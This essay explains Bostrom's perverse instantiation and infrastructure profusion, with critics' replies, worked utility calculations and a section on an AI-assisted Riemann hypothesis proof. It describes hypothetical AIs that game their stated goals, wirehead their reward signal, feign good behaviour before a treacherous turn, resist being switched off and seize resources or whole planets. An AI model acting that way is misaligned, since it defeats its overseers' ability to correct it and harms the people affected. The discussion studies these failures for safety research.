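# Perverse instantiation in Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence

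## What is perverse instantiation, and would a superintelligence not know what we meant?

Perverse instantiation is a possible failure of advanced AI in which a system satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes it in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines far more intelligent than people. In his best-known example, an AI with the goal of making us smile paralyses our facial muscles into smiles.

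A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. In the simplest case, it is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent picks the plan with the highest expected number. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, such as resources and self-preservation.

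Most failed AI projects would do little harm, and somebody could try again. Bostrom calls a failure malignant when it causes an existential catastrophe. In *Superintelligence 12*, her 2014 reading-group notes on the chapter, Katja Grace points out that such a failure allows no second try, and that the project must first have gone remarkably well, since only an extremely competent agent could do so much damage. In the worst case, the AI would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to determine the future without effective opposition, and nobody could correct a badly chosen goal.

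The idea is much older than the term. Grace mentions King Midas, the genies of folklore, and "With Folded Hands", a story from 1947. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose work Bostrom draws on, illustrated it with an imaginary machine in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The machine, called the Outcome Pump, resets time until a specified outcome occurs. It has a Regret Button, and it avoids any future in which the user presses that button. In Yudkowsky's example, a burning beam crushes the user before he can reach the button.

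The closest precursor to Bostrom's own example comes from an argument between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, which Loosemore (2014) quotes at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. Suppose engineers train a neural network to recognise smiling human faces and hard-wire an AI to pursue whatever the network recognises. Yudkowsky asked whether the network would also recognise a microscopic picture of a smiley face. If so, a powerful enough AI might fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard answered that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could hardly be too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. Others have since repeated versions of his answer, and most of the dispute below is about whether it works.

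### Bostrom's examples

Bostrom's list (pages 120 to 122 of the 2014 hardback) reads like a negotiation in which the programmers keep amending the contract.

In one of Bostrom's examples, programmers give an AI the goal "Make us smile", with jokes or perhaps a generally pleasanter world in mind. The AI instead paralyses human facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. This satisfies the goal as stated, which specifies a facial expression but not what normally makes people smile. A summary of the chapter for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, attributes the programmers' oversight to biases and filters that stop certain options from occurring to people, and says an AI may lack those filters.

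So the programmers add a condition: "Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles". This rules out the paralysis but not causes further upstream, so the AI stimulates the part of the motor cortex that controls the face. The smiles look the same as before and the people are no happier, because the goal still requires only smiles.

A better repair is to specify the inner state instead of the outward sign, as in "Make us happy". A frozen grin no longer counts, but the new goal leaves open how the happiness comes about and what sort of life it belongs to, so the AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom adds that the AI might instead copy our minds into computers, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record a minute of the resulting ecstasy and replay it for ever on fast hardware. Provided the copies count as "us", this produces far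 more happiness than electrodes in living brains could, so the AI would prefer it. A one-minute loop is not what anyone means by happiness, but to rule it out somebody has to write down what they do mean, which is a hard problem of its own.

Bostrom's next example is the goal "Act so as to avoid the pangs of bad conscience". It relies on guilt, which keeps many people decent, rather than describing an outcome, so the programmers don't have to list every forbidden act. But a pang is a feeling, and one can avoid a feeling by removing the capacity for it, so the AI cuts out whatever module produces its guilt.

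The last goal, "Maximize the time-discounted integral of your future reward signal", avoids the trouble with everyday words because engineers can write it down exactly. If r(t) is the reward signal at time t and ρ is the rate at which later reward counts for less, the AI maximises the integral of e^(−ρt) r(t) over all future time. The perverse instantiation is wireheading, in which the AI seizes control of the signal and clamps it at its maximum. If the signal can never exceed some value R, the integral can never exceed R/ρ. An AI that holds the signal at R from now on reaches that ceiling, so earning reward as intended could at best match wireheading.

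Grace notes that animals also act for the sake of internal states, but that an AI with good access to its own internals can reach those states much more directly. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, considers a partial defence. An AI rewarded through a camera pointed at a pile of paperclips may learn to stare at photographs of paperclips, but an AI that has to satisfy several different signals at once would be harder to fool in this way. He concedes that the defence helps less against a system that can redesign itself, because it can short-circuit the reward pathway from the inside.

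Wireheading seems to harm only the AI's owners. Whether that would remain true depends on what the AI does to protect its clamped reward signal, which is part of the question of limited goals.

### Why the perverse plan scores higher

Bostrom's AI picks the perverse plan because that plan satisfies the stated criterion more fully or more reliably than the plan the programmers had in mind. The AI doesn't have to be malicious, whereas the genie of folklore often twists a wish to teach somebody a lesson.

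A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An AI has ten units of effort, and its goal is to maximise smile-hours; human welfare is not part of the goal. Each unit used on jokes produces 1 smile-hour and raises welfare by 1 point. Each unit used on paralysing faces produces 3 smile-hours and lowers welfare by 5 points.

| How the AI spends its ten units | Smile-hours | Welfare |
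|---|---|---|
| All on jokes | 10 | +10 |
| Eight on jokes, two on paralysis | 14 | −2 |
| All on paralysis | 30 | −50 |

Until the AI learns how to paralyse faces, its best plan is to tell jokes all day. Smile-hours and welfare rise together, and anyone watching would conclude that smile-hours are an excellent thing to maximise. Once the AI learns the technique, every unit it moves from jokes to paralysis gains 2 smile-hours, so it moves all ten, and welfare falls from +10 to −50.

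New options never lower the best score an agent can achieve by its own criterion, because it can always ignore them. But using them can reduce human welfare if the criterion leaves it out. This is why Bostrom expects a poorly stated goal to become more dangerous as the agent becomes more capable.

The same example shows why the programmers' first amendment accomplishes so little. Suppose they forbid paralysis, and stimulating the motor cortex yields 2.9 smile-hours per unit with the same loss of welfare. The AI's best plan now gives 29 smile-hours, one fewer than before, and welfare is still −50.

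However, perverse instantiation occurs only if a perverse plan exists, the AI finds it, and it outscores the intended one. If paralysis produced only 0.9 smile-hours per unit, the AI would know about it and go on telling jokes. Bostrom's examples offer some reason to expect perverse plans to outscore intended ones fairly often. A joke produces a smile only if the listener understands it and finds it funny, while an AI that acts directly on the muscle skips those steps, at which the attempt could fail. This pattern is plausible and holds for all five of his goals, but that doesn't prove it holds for every goal somebody might write.

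### The objection from understanding

A stronger form of Hibbard's complaint is that a superintelligence would know enough about people to understand that nobody who asks for happiness is asking for electrodes. Why would it do something that it knows its programmers never meant?

Bostrom grants that the AI may understand what we meant. But the goal it pursues is our happiness, and carrying out the programmers' intentions is no part of that goal, so "the AI will care about what we meant only instrumentally" (p. 121). It might, for example, find out what the programmers meant so that it can pretend to share their aim until it is too strong for them to stop.

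The reply can be made more exact with the formula for expected utility, in which an agent scores a plan by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability under that plan, then adding the products. Knowing what the programmers meant is knowledge about the world, so it improves the AI's probabilities but leaves its utilities unchanged. The AI can predict that the programmers will be horrified and will try to switch it off. In the smile example, an AI that learns all about human welfare still counts 30 smile-hours in one plan and 10 in the other.

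In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom imagines how this could look from outside. An AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by behaving more or less as the sponsor intended, so it answers questions helpfully, has a delightful personality and makes money. As it becomes more capable, its performance becomes more satisfying, until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal "more fully and reliably". If it already has a decisive strategic advantage, it implants them. Otherwise, it may hide the idea until nobody can resist.

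Bostrom calls such a change of behaviour a treacherous turn. Unlike in ordinary deceit, the AI need not be hiding anything during the early period. It behaves well because that is its best plan at the time. Tests from that period would be accurate but would still mislead the people who ran them. The IEET summary remarks that assumptions of this sort have significant epistemic costs. If a safe AI and an unsafe one behave identically until it is too late, we learn very little from good behaviour, and it becomes hard to say what evidence could count against the worry.

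### Loosemore's contradiction

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thinks the scenario is incoherent. His 2014 paper criticises earlier versions of it, mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. In one version, a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, and he finds it odd to call a machine that has the same idea superintelligent.

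Loosemore's main argument is that an intelligent machine would take its own fallibility into account. It would know that its reasoning sometimes goes wrong, because many of its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, its probabilities contain mistakes and it has to cut its searches short. If the programmers tell it that the plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip comes from a design error, and it carries on regardless, it must be treating its conclusions as beyond question while knowing that they are not. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, adds that a machine able to ignore so large an inconsistency would surely have ignored others as it developed, and so would never have become superintelligent. Loosemore thinks it would more likely notice the flaw and redesign itself.

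The argument wrongly assumes that an AI that ignores a protest must be claiming infallibility. A commenter on the longer version imagined programmers who write code that maximises a quantity B001, which they take to be benevolence. The AI later works out, correctly, that they would have preferred B002. The commenter asked why a machine built to maximise B001 would then switch to B002. Loosemore answered that the commenter was repeating the argument his paper had demolished. But the paper finds a contradiction only in a machine that refuses to revise its beliefs. As *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, another forum reply, points out, the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario listens to the protests, understands them and agrees that its programmers now see its goal as a mistake.

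The point about growing up fails for a related reason. A machine that dismisses evidence about the world predicts badly, so its plans fail, but continuing to maximise B001 after learning about B002 doesn't make a machine's predictions any worse. The goal therefore need not limit its intelligence.

Loosemore is more convincing about design. He proposes checking code that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea but worried that an AI with the goal of maximising the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why an AI that must consult the programmers before it acts did not consult them about the rewiring.

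Yudkowsky and Loosemore are describing different machines. Yudkowsky's is built to increase approval, which it can do by tampering with the people who give it. Loosemore's must get approval for every plan, including any plan to tamper with those people. This is clearly the better design, though someone must still define what counts as a plan and what counts as free approval, and an AI may influence people by means they have already allowed. But Bostrom's reply does not show that such a design must fail.

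### Whose machine is this?

Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier form of Loosemore's objection in 2013. He argued that by the time a superintelligence understands human values better than we do, it already has a goal, which comes from code people wrote when the machine was far simpler. The programmers cannot ask the finished superintelligence how to write its starting code. They also cannot just tell the early version to become friendly once it is clever enough to know what friendliness is, because that instruction is code too, and the machine at that stage is not yet intelligent enough to work out what they meant by it. Bensinger does not deny that a machine could have the goal of following our true intentions, but he says that anyone who knew how to build one would already have solved the problem.

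Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, doubts that the kind of machine under debate will ever exist. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review essay that shares the book's title, reproduces Bostrom's five goals and accepts the lesson that short summaries of human values carry their usual meaning only within human culture. He then asks what follows for an AI that has no explicit utility function and absorbs values through long interaction with people. He admits that such an AI could learn the wrong lessons or take a treacherous turn. Still, he reads the examples as a refutation of "certain simplistic approaches" to building and instructing an AI, and denies that they establish anything general about machine intelligence. He also objects that Bostrom reasons about all possible minds, when the ones we get will be those that people build and teach.

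Loosemore makes a similar complaint about what he calls Canonical Logical AI, a design with explicit symbols, goal statements and a utility function. He prefers systems in which huge numbers of weak constraints settle into balance and no single line of code specifies the whole goal. He counts about seven billion general intelligences of this kind, all of them human, and none of the logical kind. But people are an awkward example for him, since they can understand that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction and still use contraception. Knowing what a motive was "for" does not oblige anyone to serve that purpose, even in a mind made of weak constraints.

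Still, Goertzel's point about scope seems right. Bostrom's reply applies only if the stated criterion, whatever it turns out to be, drives the AI's choices. In that case, Hibbard's objection fails, because more understanding only makes the AI better at pursuing the criterion.

In the smile example, suppose the AI's final goal is to do what its programmers meant, but it is unsure what that was. It assigns a 95% probability to welfare and 5% to smile-hours. Suppose also that the two scales are comparable, which is a large assumption. Ten units of jokes score 10 on either reading. Ten units of paralysis score −50 if the programmers meant welfare and +30 if they meant smile-hours, for an expected score of −46. The AI therefore tells jokes. It would do so as long as it gave welfare a probability above 25%, so it does not need to understand us especially well. Anything more it learns about what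 we meant is now directly relevant to what it does.

Bostrom discusses similar designs later in the book, and Petersen builds his case on them. If a final goal is too complex to write out, the AI has to learn it, and an agent that learns its final goal is in effect reasoning about what to want. Bostrom's reply depends on a sharp distinction between what the AI knows and what it pursues, which then begins to become less clear. Petersen is somewhat optimistic for this reason, but he grants that nobody knows how to specify the criterion by which the AI would judge its guesses about the goal. Yudkowsky had the same difficulty in mind when he warned that a programmer who tries to write "do what I mean" into the code can get that wrong too.

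## Why would a limited goal not keep the AI's actions limited?

An AI could produce exactly the result its programmers wanted and still do enormous harm in the process. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion (pages 122 to 125 of the hardback), in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure that serves some goal, at humanity's expense.

Bostrom's clearest example is the "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe". He imagines an AI whose final goal is to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true. The AI turns the solar system into computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and its raw material includes the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. The answer is harmless, and all the damage comes from the hardware the AI builds to find it. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder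 of MIT's AI laboratory, had earlier suggested much the same danger.

In perverse instantiation, the damage lies in the outcome that satisfies the goal, like the paralysed faces in the smile example. Bostrom separates this from infrastructure profusion, though the IEET summary treats infrastructure profusion as a special form of perverse instantiation. Both occur in his example of an AI that manages a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI uses up first the Earth and then much of the observable universe. Because the owners did want some paperclips, Bostrom counts only harm from the excess paperclips as perverse instantiation, and he counts harm from the factories as infrastructure profusion. The distinction matters for repairing the goal, because capping the number of paperclips removes the excess but doesn't limit the factories.

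### Why a wireheaded AI would expand

Bostrom argues that an AI would still have reason to act after setting its own reward signal to the maximum, because it would need to protect the signal, much as an addict has to protect a drug supply. Keeping the signal high may take only a small part of the AI's capacity, and the AI can use the rest to make the signal last.

A signal that stays at its maximum R for ever is worth R/ρ, where ρ is again the yearly discount rate. If accidents or angry owners could end the signal for good, at a steady rate of h per year, its expected worth falls to R/(ρ + h). With ρ and h both at 0.01, it is worth 50R. Defences that reduce h to 0.001 raise this to about 91R. The ceiling is 100R, so further defences add less and less but still add something. Bostrom says that an AI with no more ideas for defences could build extra computers to look for some.

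Bostrom makes a similar point in chapter 7 about goals that concern only one small region of space. The AI could use matter from distant stars to calculate better plans for its region or to fortify it. This would take few resources, since one self-reproducing probe can build all the others. But he limits the claim to a superintelligence without serious rivals. Agents that lack the technology, or that compete with others of similar power, may not find expansion worthwhile.

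### Repairing the paperclip goal

An AI told to make "as many paperclips as possible" has a use for every atom it can reach. A programmer might ask for at least one million instead, but Bostrom thinks the AI may well keep going after it has made a million. A "sensible Bayesian agent", one that adjusts its probabilities as evidence comes in, never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded, because its sensors or memory could be wrong. Extra paperclips slightly reduce the chance that it has fallen short, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid making them, so it keeps making them.

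If the goal is to make exactly one million paperclips, a surplus counts as failure, so the AI stops production at one million. But it can still count and recount the paperclips and inspect each one for defects. It can also build computronium to help it think of obscure ways it might have failed, such as having hallucinated the whole production run.

If the target is between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips, small miscounts are harmless and the AI becomes confident sooner that it has succeeded. But a margin of a thousand paperclips doesn't protect against false memories. The probability of failure is lower but not zero, so Bostrom's argument still applies.

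Bostrom's last variant keeps the same goal but changes how the AI chooses a plan. The AI accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance of success. Building a single factory would surely pass this test, but so would far more extravagant plans, and nothing in the rule makes the AI choose a modest one. The first plan it considers might be to do whatever makes success most probable, in which case it would accept that plan and behave just as a maximiser would.

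This argument is weaker than the one about counting. Bostrom argued that an AI with a numerical target would prefer infrastructure profusion, but he shows only that the 95% rule permits it. How often the rule would lead to disaster depends on the order in which the AI considers plans, which its designers can partly control. They could make it consider small plans first, but they would then need a way to measure a plan's size.

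### What one more count is worth

Suppose that utility is 1 if the AI has made exactly one million paperclips and 0 if it hasn't. Expected utility is then the probability of success, which the AI puts at 0.999999 when the factory finishes. Recounting the paperclips raises this probability only because the AI can correct any mistake it finds. If a recount finds and corrects nine out of ten possible mistakes, the probability rises to 0.9999999. Recounting therefore adds 0.0000009 to expected utility, while halting adds nothing, so the AI recounts.

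| Recounts so far | Probability of success | Gain from one more recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999999 | 0.0000009 |
| 1 | 0.9999999 | 0.00000009 |
| 2 | 0.99999999 | 0.000000009 |

The gain shrinks tenfold each time and never reaches zero. This reasoning rests on Good's theorem, according to which free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) connects the theorem with the idea that nearly all agents would seek information. But the information can have zero value. For example, an AI that had no means of correcting a shortfall would have no reason to look for one.

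If each recount subtracted 0.000001 from the AI's utility, the first recount would lose more expected utility than it gained, so the AI would halt. With half that penalty, it would recount once and then halt. Removing all the doubt that remains when the factory finishes is worth only 0.000001 to the AI, so it would never accept a larger penalty to do so, whether by counting or by dismantling Jupiter. Even a tiny penalty would therefore keep the AI from dismantling Jupiter, provided its utility function includes that penalty.

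Bostrom's argument holds only if acting has little or no downside for the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same condition to the rule that new options never lower an agent's best score, because acquiring real resources takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response.

Bostrom's assumptions remove most of the drawbacks of further action that restrain ordinary agents. One reader who commented on *Superintelligence 12* thought that an AI would respect property rights for a very long time, since people would otherwise switch it off. Another answered that it would do so only until it could overpower them. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage has little to fear from other people's responses, and if its goal has no deadline, it also loses nothing by delay. The programmers therefore have to write a penalty for further action into the goal themselves.

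Setting the right penalties is harder than the recounting example suggests. If the AI is penalized only for counting, it can build better cameras instead. A penalty large enough to prevent needless recounts may also be far too small to prevent a takeover at the start of the project. Suppose an ordinary factory offers a 95% chance of success, while seizing the country first, so that nobody can interfere, offers 99%. The seizure adds 0.04 to the probability of success, so the penalty needed to prevent it is more than 40,000 times the one that stopped the recount. Somebody has to decide what to penalize and by how much, and because the penalties are part of the final goal, a mistake in them is a mistake in that goal.

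### Would such an AI work at all?

Some critics doubt that a strict maximiser could get far enough to be dangerous. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that it would have to evaluate far too many possible sequences of steps, and that open-ended aims such as power would add even more. One of Grace's readers likewise appealed to Herbert Simon, the economist who observed that people settle for a good enough option because they cannot compute the best one.

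This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could consider every possible plan. But a chess program doesn't examine every continuation either, and it still picks the move it rates highest among those it has examined. An AI that uses shortcuts to find plans and ranks them by probability of success would still rank another recount above stopping.

Grace also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He points out that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom would agree, since this is close to his own orthogonality thesis. The AI in the recounting example expands because doing so slightly raises the probability that it has met its goal, not because it desires power for its own sake.

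### Short horizons, risk aversion and cheap goals

Grace suggests several kinds of preference that would make large investments in infrastructure less attractive. For example, an AI that cares only about what happens before Friday has no use for a space probe that produces results in a thousand years. This works only if the AI gives no weight at all to anything after the deadline. If it merely discounts the future, even at a rate of 1 per day, reward that arrives in 30 days still counts for about one ten-trillionth of its undiscounted value, which is enough to justify an action with no downside. A strict deadline reduces the later gain to zero, but it doesn't stop the AI from doing something drastic before Friday, and a superintelligence might be able to do a great deal in that time.

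Risk aversion, which Grace credits to a discussion by Anna Salamon, helps in a different way. An AI might be able to either make a million paperclips for certain or attempt a takeover with a 1% chance of yielding a trillion and a 99% chance of leaving it with one. If utility is the number of paperclips, the takeover has an expected utility of about 10 billion, so the AI attempts it. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of that number, the safe option scores 6 and the takeover 0.12, so the AI chooses the safe option. This protection depends on the takeover being risky, because if the AI is sure of winning, the takeover scores 12 and the AI attempts it. Risk aversion doesn't help with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips, because the only possible results are success and failure, and the AI prefers a higher chance of success.

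An AI whose goal takes few resources to achieve has more reason to start on it right away than to spend years preparing. But it might still keep acting after it has finished, to make sure it succeeded. Grace uses the goal of making ten paperclips, which takes almost no resources, to show why an AI might never stop checking.

### Asking for a small effect on the world

Bostrom allows that a suitable penalty for large effects could prevent infrastructure profusion. On pages 140 and 141 he discusses "domesticity", giving an AI final goals that limit the scope of its ambitions and activities. His example is a machine that answers questions. If its only goal were to answer as accurately as possible, it might repeat the Riemann catastrophe, or arrange for people to ask it easy questions. A domestic version would aim to answer correctly while affecting the world as little as possible, apart from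 the effects of giving honest answers.

Bostrom thinks programmers are more likely to succeed in specifying a limit on the AI's impact than a goal for running the world. But the AI has to measure impact the way we do. If it measures impact by the weight of matter moved, for instance, a new steel factory counts as an enormous impact, while releasing a few grams of an engineered virus counts as almost none.

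One of Grace's readers thought the problem was much easier to solve. He proposed the goal "Make 10 paperclips and then do nothing", on the conditions that the AI not kill people, disturb the world or prevent it from going on as usual. He argued that any perverse way of achieving this would break one of the conditions, and that programmers who can specify ten paperclips should be able to specify the rest.

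Another reader replied that making paperclips already disturbs the world by a few grams of metal, so the ban on disturbing the world must begin only once the paperclips exist, which leaves the AI free to kill everybody first. This seems unfair to the proposal, since a ban on killing people could apply from the start. A further reply describes an AI that seizes the planet as a precaution and, ages later, makes exactly ten paperclips in an armoured factory before shutting down permanently. But seizing the planet also breaks the conditions. An AI that had correctly adopted the whole goal would be certain to fail if it did this, and would only slightly improve its chance of making the paperclips.

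The reader is therefore right that his goal would remove the incentive to expand. He is less convincing when he says that the conditions are no harder to specify than the paperclips. One can test a paperclip with a ruler and a sheet of paper, but to test whether the world is "going on as usual", one must compare it with what would have happened without the AI and have a rule for which differences matter. Another commenter preferred a simple cap on energy, which is easier to measure, but he wanted it to "somehow" include all activity under the AI's control.

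### The Riemann hypothesis without the catastrophe

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Bostrom's imaginary AI dismantled the solar system for this result, but the actual proof was completed without doing so.

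Bostrom's argument concerns an agent whose unbounded final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis and which has a decisive strategic advantage. Claude had no such advantage and worked on a task under the direction of the mathematician Levent Alpöge, so this case doesn't test the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a report of months of repeated, expert-guided work. But *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, finds the achievement frightening. He argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, so an AI capable of taking control may be close.

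The proof does show that an AI can do very difficult work as a bounded task, with people deciding what to attempt and when the result is good enough. The checking was also bounded. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the exported proof. Two of those programs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, although that guarantee assumes set theory. This leaves a slight doubt of the kind that would keep Bostrom's AI counting, but the communities declared full confidence after about a day.

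## Why does this count against writing an AI's values by hand?

The most direct way to give an AI good values would be for programmers to write out its complete final goal by hand, for example as a utility function. Bostrom calls this explicit representation and thinks it is close to hopeless, for two reasons. First, he claims that programmers cannot define a value such as happiness in code. Second, even a value they did manage to define might have a perverse instantiation.

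The examples in chapter 8 support only the adequacy claim. When Bostrom discusses the goal "Make us happy", he assumes that the programmers have somehow defined happiness for the AI, and the AI still implants electrodes in the pleasure centers of our brains.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives another example of a goal that can be stated precisely but still goes wrong. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI would be curious and creative if its goal were to find data with regularities that it did not know about but could quickly learn. A programmer could state this goal mathematically, because it concerns only data and compression. But the AI could build a machine that encrypts very regular data, watch the apparently random output for a long time, and then show itself the key. A huge amount of data would suddenly become predictable, and the AI would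 score extremely well without having discovered anything.

### Happiness in machine code

Bostrom argues for the expression claim in chapter 12 (pages 185 to 187). Programmers cannot list every possible situation and give each one a value, because anything much more complicated than noughts and crosses has too many situations, so they need a formula. If they want the AI to promote happiness, the formula has to define happiness, because no programming language has a built-in term for it. Defining it as the enjoyment of human potential only replaces one undefined word with several others. The programmers have to keep defining terms until they reach ones the machine already has, which are ultimately mathematical operators and memory addresses.

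Bostrom compares this with vision. Finding the pepper jar in a kitchen feels effortless, but the brain does an enormous amount of work to turn nerve signals into a picture of the room. He thinks our wishes seem simple for the same reason, because we never notice the mental work behind them. He concludes that completely coding any plausible human value into a superintelligence that is free to act in the world is "hopelessly out of reach".

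A reader of *Superintelligence 20*, the reading-group notes on this chapter, separates three jobs: working out what we want, stating it formally, and getting an AI to pursue it. Even the first is hard. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) describe an experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women, asked which face was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected. Very few men noticed, and the others readily explained their supposed choice. Some said they liked her smile, although the woman they had chosen looked solemn. This is good evidence that programmers could not find a formula for what we want by introspection, but weaker evidence that no such formula exists.

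### Rules and consequences

Chapter 9 (pages 139 and 140) discusses a similar approach called "direct specification", in which programmers explicitly state the AI's values or rules. They can write rules for the AI to obey, or they can describe the outcomes it should bring about.

Bostrom's example of a rule is Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. If this means that the robot must minimise the probability of harm, Asimov's other two laws never apply, since some available action will always change that probability slightly. The programmers also have to decide how a large risk to a few people compares with a small risk to many, and whether stopping a sadist from tormenting his victim harms the sadist. They must define who counts as human and explain why animals and digital minds don't matter. Danaher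 (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, adds that a powerful robot might put everyone into an artificial coma to keep them from harm.

Human laws are vague too, but Bostrom thinks societies manage to live under them because legislators can revise a bad law, and because judges and juries refuse to apply a law in ways its drafters obviously never wanted. Rules written into an AI's code would have no judge or jury to do this. He thinks humans probably can't write a detailed set of rules for all circumstances and get it right the first time.

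Describing outcomes instead of rules also causes problems. Bostrom considers an AI that maximises the balance of pleasure over pain. It might fill the universe with matter arranged to maximise pleasure, and to save resources it would leave out whatever its definition of pleasure does not require, such as memory, language and perception. Bostrom is unsure how good this would be even if the definition were right. If the definition is slightly wrong, the AI may leave out something that consciousness depends on and fill the universe with computation that nobody experiences.

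Soares explains why a small omission from a goal can do so much harm. Suppose an AI's goal is to have as many objects as possible that look like happy people. In ordinary life, such objects are nearly always real people, so the goal doesn't seem to need a clause about size or moral worth. But 70 tonnes of material would make either 1,000 bodies of 70 kilograms each or 70 million dolls of one gram each, so the AI makes the dolls. An AI that maximises a goal will often push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme, because doing so frees resources for what the goal counts.

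### The argument from counterexamples

Danaher sets out an argument, based on Muehlhauser and Helm, against programmers borrowing a definition of the good from moral philosophy. Every moral rule we know of has counterexamples, in which following the rule leads to something terrible. A familiar one for consequentialism is the surgeon who kills a healthy person to give the organs to five patients. People recoil from this because of shared intuitions and background beliefs. An AI that has only the theory may lack those intuitions, so it may go ahead.

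Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce, permanently and throughout the universe, whatever moral theory we give it. If the theory says to minimise suffering, the genie could painlessly kill everyone. If it says to satisfy human desires, the genie could find it easier to rewire everybody to want only to lie on the ground, because people's existing desires conflict with each other's and are often inconsistent within one person. Muehlhauser and Helm admit they cannot show that every theory would turn out badly. They list more than a dozen they have not tested and invite readers to try them.

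A counterexample shows that a theory sometimes gives the wrong answer, but not that following it would cause a catastrophe. A world run according to a theory that was wrong only about organ transplants might be very good. The argument is much stronger when the AI is a maximiser, because it searches for the situations that rank highest under its theory, however unusual, and then creates them on a large scale. Philosophers' counterexamples tend to be unusual situations of this kind.

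### From five bad goals to every goal

Bostrom's five failed goals do not prove that every goal fails. Each is also only one sentence long, and nobody would expect a serious project to define an AI's values in one sentence.

Bostrom says it is much easier to convince ourselves that we have found a safe goal than to find one, though he doesn't claim that a safe goal is impossible. He relies on two further premises. The first is that a superintelligence would be better than we are at finding perverse plans, so our failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The second is that if the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, we won't get another try.

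Reviewers are less likely to find every flaw in a complex goal than in a simple one, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that a goal has 20 flaws, any one of which would be fatal, and that reviewers have an independent 90% chance of finding each. They find all 20 with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the goal has only two flaws, they find both 81% of the time. Better reviewers, with a 99% chance of finding each flaw, would find all 20 about 82% of the time. In ordinary engineering, even a 12% chance might be tolerable, because engineers could release the product and repair it when it failed.

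Bostrom's pessimism therefore depends on human values having many parts that we could get wrong separately. Soares takes this from Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile. On this thesis, a mistake about one component, such as respect for freedom, could destroy nearly everything worthwhile. Soares assumes the thesis and leaves its defence to others.

Neither of Bostrom's added premises concerns writing the goal by hand. Soares describes an AI that learns its goal from examples in which people rated happy humans high and suffering humans low. Nobody thought to include mechanical dolls that imitate happiness, so the AI may learn to value the dolls. In chapter 12, Bostrom similarly concedes that an AI told to realise the values described in a sealed letter might still interpret the description perversely. The adequacy claim is a reason to be careful with any criterion a superintelligence will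 maximise. If hand-coding is worse than the alternatives, it is mainly because of the expression claim.

Bostrom allows that explicit coding might work for extraordinarily simple goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, provided we cared about nothing else. He also sees some promise in it for domesticity.

| Goal | Can programmers write it in code? | How could it still go wrong? |
|---|---|---|
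| Calculate digits of pi | Yes | The AI turns everything into computers |
| Maximise future reward | Yes | The AI seizes the reward signal |
| Have little effect on the world | Perhaps | The AI measures "effect" differently from us |
| Make people happy | Bostrom thinks not | The AI implants electrodes |

For everything else, Bostrom turns to value learning, in which the AI has to find out what its final goal is and improves its guesses over time. He also considers indirect normativity, in which programmers specify a process for finding the right values, such as working out what we would want after long and careful thought.

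### Petersen's argument from learning

Petersen thinks a good outcome is more likely than Bostrom allows, because an AI will have to learn its goals. He points out that even the goal of making paperclips is badly underspecified. The AI must decide whether staples count, and whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long is still a paperclip. If a paperclip must have some prospect of holding paper, the AI would need to leave some paper and some people to use it. No programmer could settle all such questions in advance, so the AI will have to learn what its goal is.

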